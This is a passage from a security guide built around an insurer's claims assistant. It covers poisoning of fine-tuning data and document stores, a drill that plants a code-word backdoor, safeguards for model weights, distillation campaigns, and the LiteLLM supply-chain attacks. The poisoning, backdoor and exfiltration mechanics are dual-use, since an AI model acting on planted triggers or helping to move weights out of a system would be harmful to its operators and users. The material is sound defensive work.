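A fine-tuning set such as the insurer's 50,000 emails is small enough to read, but a few people can supply a large part of it. The insurer could cap the number of examples from any one customer. With a cap of three, an attacker would need 84 identities, each with a policy, to place 250 emails. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that collecting more honest emails would be a poor substitute for this cap. But Draganov and colleagues found that their own attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so extra clean data may help against some kinds of poisoning.

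User feedback is harder to judge because a rating contains little information. If claims handlers mark each draft as good or bad and the insurer trains on the marks, someone with a stolen account can approve every draft that offers a generous settlement. A filter cannot detect dishonesty from a single mark, but the insurer can record which account gave each mark and compare accounts with each other. It can also wait a few weeks before training on new marks, a delay that Microsoft's Tay did not have, so that there is time to discover a stolen account.

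The document store that an assistant searches needs different treatment because the model doesn't train on it. A single false document takes effect as soon as the search finds it. Random sampling is nearly useless for catching one document, since reviewers who read 1.2% of the store have a 1.2% chance of finding it, compared with a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250. Hu and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers planted backdoors in an agent's memory or its searchable documents.

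On the other hand, a bad document is easy to remove. Once the insurer deletes it and any copy in the search index, the assistant stops using it, without any retraining. For its own policy wordings and internal rules, the insurer can store a hash of each approved version and have the software reject any document that doesn't match. It can't do this for customers' emails, which nobody has approved.

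### Who owns each check

Neither the agencies nor NIST's outline specifies who in an organisation should do each check. If nobody assigns the checks, the data scientists will probably end up doing all of them, including those that delay their own releases. The insurer could divide the work like this.

| Check | Owner | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | Head of claims for emails, purchasing manager for bought data and models | Refuse a source or a supplier |
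| Hashes and signed records | Data engineers | Stop a training run |
| Filters and reading of samples | Data scientists, with an experienced claims handler | Remove or set aside examples |
| Write access | Security team | Withdraw anyone's access |
| Tests for planted behaviour | A tester outside the training team | Block a release |
| Rollback | Manager of the running assistant | Restore an older model without asking first |
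| Document store | A named owner for each folder | Delete a document |

The table includes a claims handler because a data scientist may not notice that an email describes a type of cover the company has never sold. The tester should report to someone other than the person responsible for delivering the new model on time. In a small firm, two people may have to fill all the roles in the table, in which case the most important rule is that neither approves their own changes.

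The insurer can run drills for data poisoning much as it does for phishing. A security engineer makes a copy of the training data and adds 250 invented emails that teach the model to end its reply with a harmless code word whenever a certain phrase appears. The engineer keeps a list of these emails and tells nobody else. The team then runs its usual checks on the copy and trains a test model that never reaches a customer. The engineer counts how many of the 250 emails the filters and readers caught, checks whether the tester found the code word, and times how long the team takes to produce a clean model after seeing the list.

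## Watching the model itself: stolen weights and mass querying

A model trained on clean data can still be stolen. A thief can copy its weights, or a competitor can train an imitation on its answers, a method called model extraction. Anthropic has described its defences against both.

### Locking up the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes filters that block dangerous answers and security controls that protect the weights. The filters depend on these controls, because someone who stole the weights could run the model unfiltered.

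Most of the more than 100 security controls follow the practice of other careful companies. One of them, two-person authorisation, requires an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and wait for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights unless the second person approves requests without reading them.

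Anthropic considers its limit on outgoing data more unusual. It caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If S is the size of a file in gigabytes and B is the speed of the connection in gigabits per second, the transfer time in seconds is

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

because a byte contains eight bits. The sizes and speeds in this table are illustrative.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time with a cap of 10 megabits per second |
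|---|---|---|---|
| A large model | 500 GB | 6.7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 125 GB | 1.7 minutes | 28 hours |
| The insurer's fine-tuned model | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| 600,000 customer records | 6 GB | 5 seconds | 80 minutes |

The cap gives security staff days instead of minutes to notice the theft of a large model. It hardly restricts normal use because the model's usual output is text, which is tiny compared with the weights. If the servers sent customers four megabytes of text a second, roughly a million tokens, a thief who hid the weights in one hundredth of that traffic would need 145 days to get them out.

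The cap has to cover all outgoing traffic together, or a thief could split the file across many connections. It also has to allow for compression, which reduces the model's quality somewhat but may still leave it worth stealing. The cap protects the insurer much less, because the insurer's model and records are small enough to be copied out overnight, and it does not stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

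In 2025, Anthropic called its cap preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. Its staff and outside firms test its systems by attacking them, but the report doesn't give the results, so outsiders can't judge how far a skilled thief would get.

### Which thieves the defences should stop

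The US research institute RAND proposed five security levels for such defences in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
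| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these organisations |

ASL-3 comes closest to SL3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop organised criminals, corporate spies and states that attack many targets with standard methods. Anthropic does not claim that it would stop a state that singles out the company, and argues that a model at this level would not make such a state much more dangerous. That may be true for weapons, but a government could also want the weights for its own AI industry or its military.

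ASL-3 also falls short of SL3 on insiders, because Anthropic excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised the company in May 2025 for narrowing this requirement about a week before it announced the new protections. The criticism is fair, because a standard is weaker if a company can relax it just before having to meet it. Two-person authorisation still makes theft harder for an insider acting alone. Insider theft is a real risk at AI companies. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

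Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company now publishes security goals, including "moonshot" research on information security, and grades its own progress. It also publishes regular risk reports, which outside experts review under certain conditions. Outside review could address the lack of test results if the reviewers see them. Self-graded goals are a weaker safeguard, especially against state attackers, since Anthropic had already said that a single company might be unable to stop them.

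### Copying a model through its answers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids copying it this way, so the companies allegedly went through resellers with networks of false accounts.

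Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All of these figures come from Anthropic, and news reports such as Fortune's (2026) repeat them. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations, but it did not publish the underlying records. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

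Lawfare reports that Google and OpenAI also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' abilities. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

According to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told US senators in a June letter that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

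By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
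| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is five times the June figure, although the two periods overlap. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to it. The totals may also include exchanges that were not used for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, and that Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

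The US government has endorsed the main accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and says they also copied GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Some of its details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1.

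Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that US companies also use. The ministry had made the same two arguments in response to accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

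All the companies involved have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and cites the campaigns in arguing for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Still, three competing US developers reported the same behaviour, so large-scale distillation very probably took place. How much it improved the Chinese models is much less certain. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

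### Why limits on each account are not enough

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. According to Lawfare, the campaign described in the June letter ran from 22 April to 5 June. Its 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts average about 26 per account per day over those 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. If the exchanges were spread evenly across the accounts, no rate limit that honest customers would accept could have stopped the campaign.

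At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that pace. Running that many would have cost more, but Anthropic had already found a single reseller with more than 20,000 accounts.

Anthropic therefore looks for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts. In one typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. This looks harmless until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Software can find the variations by removing names and numbers from each prompt and counting how many accounts sent the same remaining text.

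Even a good detector will flag many honest customers if fraud is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 49,900 honest ones. Banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers, so asking flagged customers to prove their identity, as Anthropic sometimes does, is a better first response.

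Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. This is risky because an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. An insurer, for example, could send those answers to claimants.

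These defences have had some effect, but companies trying to copy a model often switch to other accounts or another model. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to others. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because the model's safeguards got in the way, then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's best model.

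### What the insurer can watch

The insurer faces less risk from distillation, because few competitors would want to copy an assistant that answers claims emails. It still needs to know whether someone has replaced its model, is misusing it or has changed how it behaves.

| Check | Signal | Likely false alarms | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model file | The file does not match its signature | A damaged download, an expired certificate | Loading software blocks the file, then the engineer on call |
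| Version record | The running version is not the approved one | An emergency rollback that nobody recorded | Manager of the assistant |
| Behaviour tests | Decisions on fixed test emails change | Random variation, outdated tests | A tester outside the training team |
| Query volume | An account sends far more requests than usual | A storm, a program stuck repeating one request | Security team |
| Similarity across accounts | Many accounts send nearly the same request | A shared template, a form letter from a consumer group | Security team |
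| Drift in outputs | The mix of answers changes over days | A storm, a price rise, a new type of policy | Data scientists and a claims handler |

To sign a model, its publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Before loading the model, the insurer's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the insurer has to sign the fine-tuned version itself.

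As with signed training data, a valid signature doesn't show that the model was sound when its publisher signed it, and an old version with known faults keeps its valid signature. The software should therefore also compare the file's hash with a record of the version the insurer has approved. The same record should list the standing instructions, software libraries and search settings, because changing any of these can alter the answers while the weights stay the same.

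After each such change, the insurer can run the assistant on the same 500 test emails. The tester should compare decisions, such as the type of claim or whether to call in a person, because the wording may vary from run to run even without a change. If the old version made 10 mistakes and the new one makes 16, chance could explain the difference, so a claims handler should read the emails on which the two versions disagree before anyone blocks the release.

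Tests before release cannot cover everything customers will write, so the insurer also needs to watch the running assistant for drift. Suppose the assistant drafts 400 replies a day and normally passes 5% of emails to a specialist. Chance alone will typically move the daily figure by about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. An alarm set at twice that distance from the average would go off by chance on about one day in 20. If the insurer watches 50 such measures, it will get two or three false alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. Setting the alarms at three times the typical movement, instead of twice, reduces false alarms to about one a week.

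A wider threshold also makes small changes harder to catch, so a patient attacker might stay below it. Weekly averages help because chance variation shrinks as the number of emails grows. They take longer to show a sudden failure, so it makes sense to use both.

### The cost of keeping the questions

The insurer has to keep records of what people asked if it wants to compare requests across accounts or investigate a change in behaviour. Those records would contain medical details, bank accounts and family disputes. They would be as attractive to a thief as the customer database, and probably easier for the insurer to overlook when securing its data.

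Anthropic's September report shows how much such records can reveal. It explained how Moonshot had rerouted its customers' requests by describing one user who was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and an engineer whose requests contained working passwords for several companies' systems. Moonshot was responsible for sending these requests to Anthropic without telling its customers, but the example also shows that a provider investigating abuse may read things that users expected nobody else to see.

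Keeping no records also creates a risk. Anthropic has agreed not to store some customers' exchanges, and its report lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways that researchers linked to hostile states avoided its controls.

The insurer could keep the full text for 30 days, and only times, account numbers, request counts and fingerprints of the text for a year. The fingerprints would still show that 40 accounts had sent the same message in March, though not what it said. The insurer would need to compute them with a secret key, because otherwise a thief could compute the fingerprints of likely messages and look for matches. Two people should have to approve any access to the full text, as they do for access to Anthropic's weights.

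The main drawback is that an investigator who learns of an attack after two months will have no text left to read. The insurer could reduce this problem by keeping the text of requests that triggered an alarm until someone closes the case.

### What a firm that rents its model cannot see

If the insurer rents a model over the internet, it never has the weights, so it can't check their signature. It sees its own requests but not those of the provider's other customers, so it can't spot a campaign spread across thousands of accounts. It may not know which model answers its requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while those customers believed they were using Kimi.

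The insurer can still run its 500 test emails every week and ask the provider to keep it on a fixed version where possible. The tests would show a sudden change, but only the provider could explain it. WaterISAC's notice for water utilities, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), advises firms that rent models to ask their suppliers how they detect account abuse and extraction. The insurer should also ask how far in advance it will be told of model changes and who may read its requests.

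Buying model access from a cheap reseller makes these risks worse. Anthropic says some resellers save their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI companies, and that SenseTime trained on such transcripts. An insurer that used a reseller to save 20% on its bill might be exposing its customers' medical histories to the reseller and to AI companies.

A firm that rents a model is best placed to watch its own access keys, because it knows what normal use looks like. Resellers often use keys stolen from legitimate companies, and in a separate case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The insurer can give each program its own key, with an alert at twice the normal daily spending and a cut-off at five times. The cut-off would also stop the assistant if a flood brought in a week's claims in one morning, so somebody must be able to raise the limit quickly.

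## Monitoring processing components: the LiteLLM compromise of 2026

Companies that rent models from several providers often keep all their access keys in a gateway, a program between their applications and the models. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that lets an application call more than 100 models in the same format. It passes each request to the right provider, logs it and enforces spending limits. It needs a working key for every provider, so Cornelißen (2026) argues in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that it holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. The machine it runs on often holds database passwords and cloud keys too.

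Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and in October.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, a free Aqua Security program that checks software for known flaws. In late February, someone stole a powerful access token from Trivy's project on GitHub. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the thief may have seen the new ones, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

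LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test, scan and publish each release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, name three weaknesses in their pipeline in *Security Townhall Updates*. It always downloaded the newest version of Trivy, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the token for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which programmers download Python software. Trend Micro points out that security scanners are unusually dangerous targets because they need broad read access to work.

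On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the machine and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program used the gateway code, but 1.82.8 did it whenever any Python program started. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) adds that the malware installed a second program that kept checking for new instructions, so uninstalling LiteLLM did not clean the machine.

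Some victims had never chosen to use LiteLLM. Several popular toolkits for building AI agents install it automatically as one of their own components.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack. According to SOCRadar, the malware started so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

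LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat this figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. It also records that the first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, when the releases would already have been gone if LiteLLM's figure were right.

The download counts support PyPI's figure of two and a half hours rather than 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week across all versions, or at most about 80,000 in 40 minutes. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. Over two and a half hours, that would be about 40% to 50% of normal traffic, which is plausible because many systems always fetch the newest version.

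The malicious versions were therefore probably available until about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM tells users to check everything they installed up to 16:00, which covers the whole period on either account. But the search scripts on the same page stop at 12:44 by default, so a team that changed only the date could have missed the last 27 minutes.

The difference also matters for estimating risk. If the insurer's build machine downloaded the newest LiteLLM at 20 random moments a day, it would have had a 43% chance of getting a malicious version in a 40-minute window and an 89% chance in a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes.

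### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 31 March it became the first organisation to publicly confirm that it was a victim of the campaign, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026).

Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, and said that it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were at work (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It did not answer specific questions about what the thieves had taken.

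The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Hartman lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had some real data, but don't confirm the total. The gang reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network.

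According to unconfirmed reports, the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Mercor promised to contact customers and contractors directly. Customers need to find out whether their data leaked and whether the intruders altered any data that Mercor later delivered. They should also replace any keys they had given Mercor. The contractors have fewer options because they can replace a passport but not their face or voice.

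### What the figure of 434,000 counts

In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that the incident had potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 "software pipelines". SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* and the OECD's AI-generated summary, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, repeated the description.

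CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the larger figure counts captured files and records of data leaving victims' machines, and that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a pipeline. A pipeline that ran 50 times a day could therefore add 50 to the total daily. Another security company, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files in an archive of the stolen data. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that 118,829 of these were data dumps from build machines, which Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains.

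An entry in CloudSEK's list of 2,500 organisations means that a stolen file probably came from that organisation's systems. It does not mean that anyone used the organisation's credentials, so not all of those listed are confirmed victims. Volkswagen, for example, appears with 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets.

Most of these organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM releases existed. SOCRadar examined 2,188 records and found that 2,085 of the organisations, or 95%, first appeared before 24 March, while only 103 first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM attack. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after TeamPCP published the malicious Trivy release, so Trivy was probably the source of most of the exposure. The true number affected through LiteLLM could be much higher, because CloudSEK identified organisations mainly from traces of their build machines and may have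 missed laptops and servers.

Most of the stolen secrets were ordinary credentials rather than AI keys. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, Amazon cloud keys from 321 and various login tokens from 1,001. A company that replaced only its AI keys would have left most of its exposed systems open.

Some of the wider harm is well established. The European Union's computer emergency team concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

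### Two arrests and a second attack

On 26 August, Australian police charged two Perth men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. The authorities allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Estimates of the number of victims still vary. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) gives more than 1,000 compromised organisations, while the police statement quoted in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) refers to thousands of businesses.

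The stolen keys remained a risk after the arrests. SOCRadar found a broker offering the data on Telegram. TechRadar reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys in August and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

LiteLLM's second compromise began on 27 May, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents went into a public repository. The team removed the file and listed the key for revocation but did not revoke it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes what followed.

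On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The platform's agents only needed to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and redirect the release system to malicious code, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

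LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, though that would have been easier to notice.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. Docker images, which bundle the program with everything it needs, stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the PyPI package. By 26 October, Martin had found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

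### What each control would have changed

The table compares the two attacks. "Users" are organisations that installed LiteLLM.

| Control | Who needed it | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | Users | Prevents infection, unless they update during the attack | The same |
| Three-day wait for new releases | Users | Prevents infection | Prevents infection |
| Component list | Users | Speeds up the search for affected machines | The same |
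| Isolated build steps | LiteLLM | Prevents theft of the publishing token | Little effect |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | LiteLLM | Probably prevents the upload | Little effect |
| Outbound traffic alerts | Users | Detect the theft, perhaps too late | The same |
| Complete key revocation | Aqua in March, LiteLLM in October | Probably prevents the whole attack | Prevents this route in |

The best evidence for pinning, which means specifying the exact version of each component, comes from LiteLLM's own Docker image. Its components were pinned, and customers who used it escaped the March attack. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

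The files behind a version number can still change. TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so even projects that had chosen a particular label could get the malware. In October, Docker labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" led to malicious images. A lock file prevents this by recording a cryptographic hash of every component, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI has also begun rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, which helps people who specify an exact version but not a hash.

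As with training data, a hash does not help if the file was already malicious when the hash was recorded. An engineer who updated the lock file at noon on 24 March would have recorded the hash of the malware. A signature would not have helped in October either, because LiteLLM's pipeline had signed the malicious release. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, according to LiteLLM (2026). This removes a key that attackers could steal, but someone who controls the pipeline could still sign a malicious release.

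Isolation would have helped LiteLLM most in March. A scanner needs access to the code it checks, but not to the token used to publish the finished product. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. With that arrangement, the malicious Trivy could still have copied LiteLLM's code, which was already public, but not the publishing token.

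Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped the March upload too. PyPI offers Trusted Publishers, a system that gives an approved pipeline a temporary credential for each release, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent token. A thief would have to use the temporary credential almost immediately. The system also lets users check whether a release came from the project's usual pipeline. The attackers bypassed that pipeline and uploaded the March releases directly.

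LiteLLM adopted several of these protections after March and still suffered the October attack. Isolation and temporary credentials protect an otherwise secure pipeline from a compromised component, but the October attacker controlled the account that owned the pipeline. To prevent the attack, LiteLLM would have needed to revoke the exposed key or give the agent platform a token that could only propose changes.

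Outbound traffic controls work best on machines with predictable jobs. The insurer's gateway needs to contact only three model providers and a few internal systems, so a firewall could block everything else. This would have stopped the gateway from sending its secrets to the attackers' domain. A build machine is harder to restrict because it has to reach GitHub, which TeamPCP's malware could also use to leak data. If the malware couldn't send the stolen data to the attackers' domain, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the data there.

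An alert without a block would have come after the secrets had left. It would still have been useful, because the company could have revoked them before anyone used them.

### Waiting for updates and patching fast

A waiting period is simple to set up. Python's main installation tools can ignore any release less than three days old, which would have kept out all three malicious versions of LiteLLM. Willison calls such delays probably the best current defence. But the setting covers only Python packages. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy through the operating system's package manager, which would have needed its own delay.

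The method also relies on someone else finding the problem. Engineers noticed the March malware because it crashed their machines, and if everyone had waited three days, nobody's machine would have crashed on the first day. Researchers who scan new packages on PyPI might still have found it, but quieter malware might go undetected for longer than three days.

A delay also holds back security fixes, which is the harder problem. Suppose LiteLLM's developers fix a flaw that lets strangers read the gateway's keys, and criminals start exploiting it a day later. A company that waits three days to update is exposed for two days. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default.

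That exception gives attackers a reason to present malware as an urgent fix. The insurer could delay ordinary updates by three days and require a person to approve anything faster. That person should confirm the flaw in a published security advisory rather than rely on the release's own description. The team can then run the new version for an hour on a test machine with fake keys and restricted internet access. This would catch malware as easy to notice as the March version, but not malware that waits a week before acting. If the affected feature isn't essential, turning it off until the delay ends may be safer than updating early or leaving it on.

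A company that discovers it is running a malicious release doesn't face this conflict. In March, such a company could immediately go back to version 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had checked against its source code.

LiteLLM faced a similar conflict as a publisher when it relaxed its approval rule in October to get fixes to users faster, and the attacker exploited the change. A supplier that needs to publish more often would do better to train more people to approve releases, each with a physical device, than to drop the device requirement.

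### Component lists for AI

In an attack like this, a company first needs to know where it has LiteLLM installed. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, including those that other components depend on. An SBOM for an AI application should also cover its models and datasets. For the insurer's assistant, it might include the following.

| Component | What to record | When the insurer would need it |
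|---|---|---|
| Agent toolkit | Version, hash, machines that run it | The toolkit has a security flaw |
| LiteLLM, installed by the toolkit | The same, and which component installed it | A malicious LiteLLM release appears |
| Trivy | Version, hash, pipelines that run it | Someone compromises a build tool |
| Downloaded base model | Publisher, version, hash, licence | Researchers find a backdoor in the model |
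| Fine-tuned model | Base model, training data version, settings | A tester finds strange behaviour |
| Customers' emails | Source, dates, hash, changes made | A claimant turns out to have sent poisoned emails |

Trivy, the scanner that exposed most of the organisations in SOCRadar's data, would be easy to omit because it is not part of the finished assistant. A list covering only the finished product would have included the insurer's copies of LiteLLM but not Trivy.

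The component list has to be generated from what is installed on the machines, because a developer writing it by hand would probably include the agent toolkit but miss the LiteLLM package it depends on. The insurer's software should produce a new list at every build and keep the old ones, since an investigator in August may need to know what was running in March.

The two main standards for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, added support for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024 respectively. But developers of leading models rarely publish a full account of their training data, so the insurer could record a downloaded model's name and hash but would have to leave most of the entry for its data blank.

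Official requirements mostly concern software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, requires makers of software products to list at least their top-level components. A supplier could meet that minimum by naming the agent toolkit without mentioning LiteLLM. NIST's outline for predictive AI does not yet fill this gap. A buyer who wants the full list, including models and datasets, should require it in the contract.

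### Responding after the keys have gone

If the insurer's build machine installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at noon on 24 March, removing the package would not be enough. Datadog advises companies to treat every secret the machine could reach as stolen, including those it could have fetched from a central password store.

The team should disconnect the infected machine and preserve a copy for investigators, then do the rest of the work from a clean computer, because the malware could steal any new keys created on the infected one. Aqua's experience shows that replacing credentials one at a time carries a similar risk, because an intruder who still has one working credential may be able to read the replacements.

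If the insurer can't revoke every credential at once, it should start with those that can publish code, create accounts or read other secrets. Cloud and customer-database keys come next, followed by keys that only let someone run a model. Creating a new key does not always disable the old one, which may explain why some of the keys Beaumont tested still worked. Someone should try each old key and confirm that the service rejects it.

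The team then needs to find out whether anyone has used the keys. Signs include logins from unfamiliar places, new cloud accounts, a jump in spending on models, and public GitHub repositories that nobody at the company created. Any version of the assistant that the machine built after noon is also suspect, so the team should rebuild it on a clean machine. Otherwise the insurer could pass the malware on to its customers, as LiteLLM did.

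All this has to happen quickly. Wiz found that TeamPCP began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of confirming that a stolen key worked. In October, within about four and a half hours of uploading the malware, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the victims' accounts could run. A company whose only administrator is asleep for eight hours could respond too late, so at least two people should be able to revoke its keys at any time of day.
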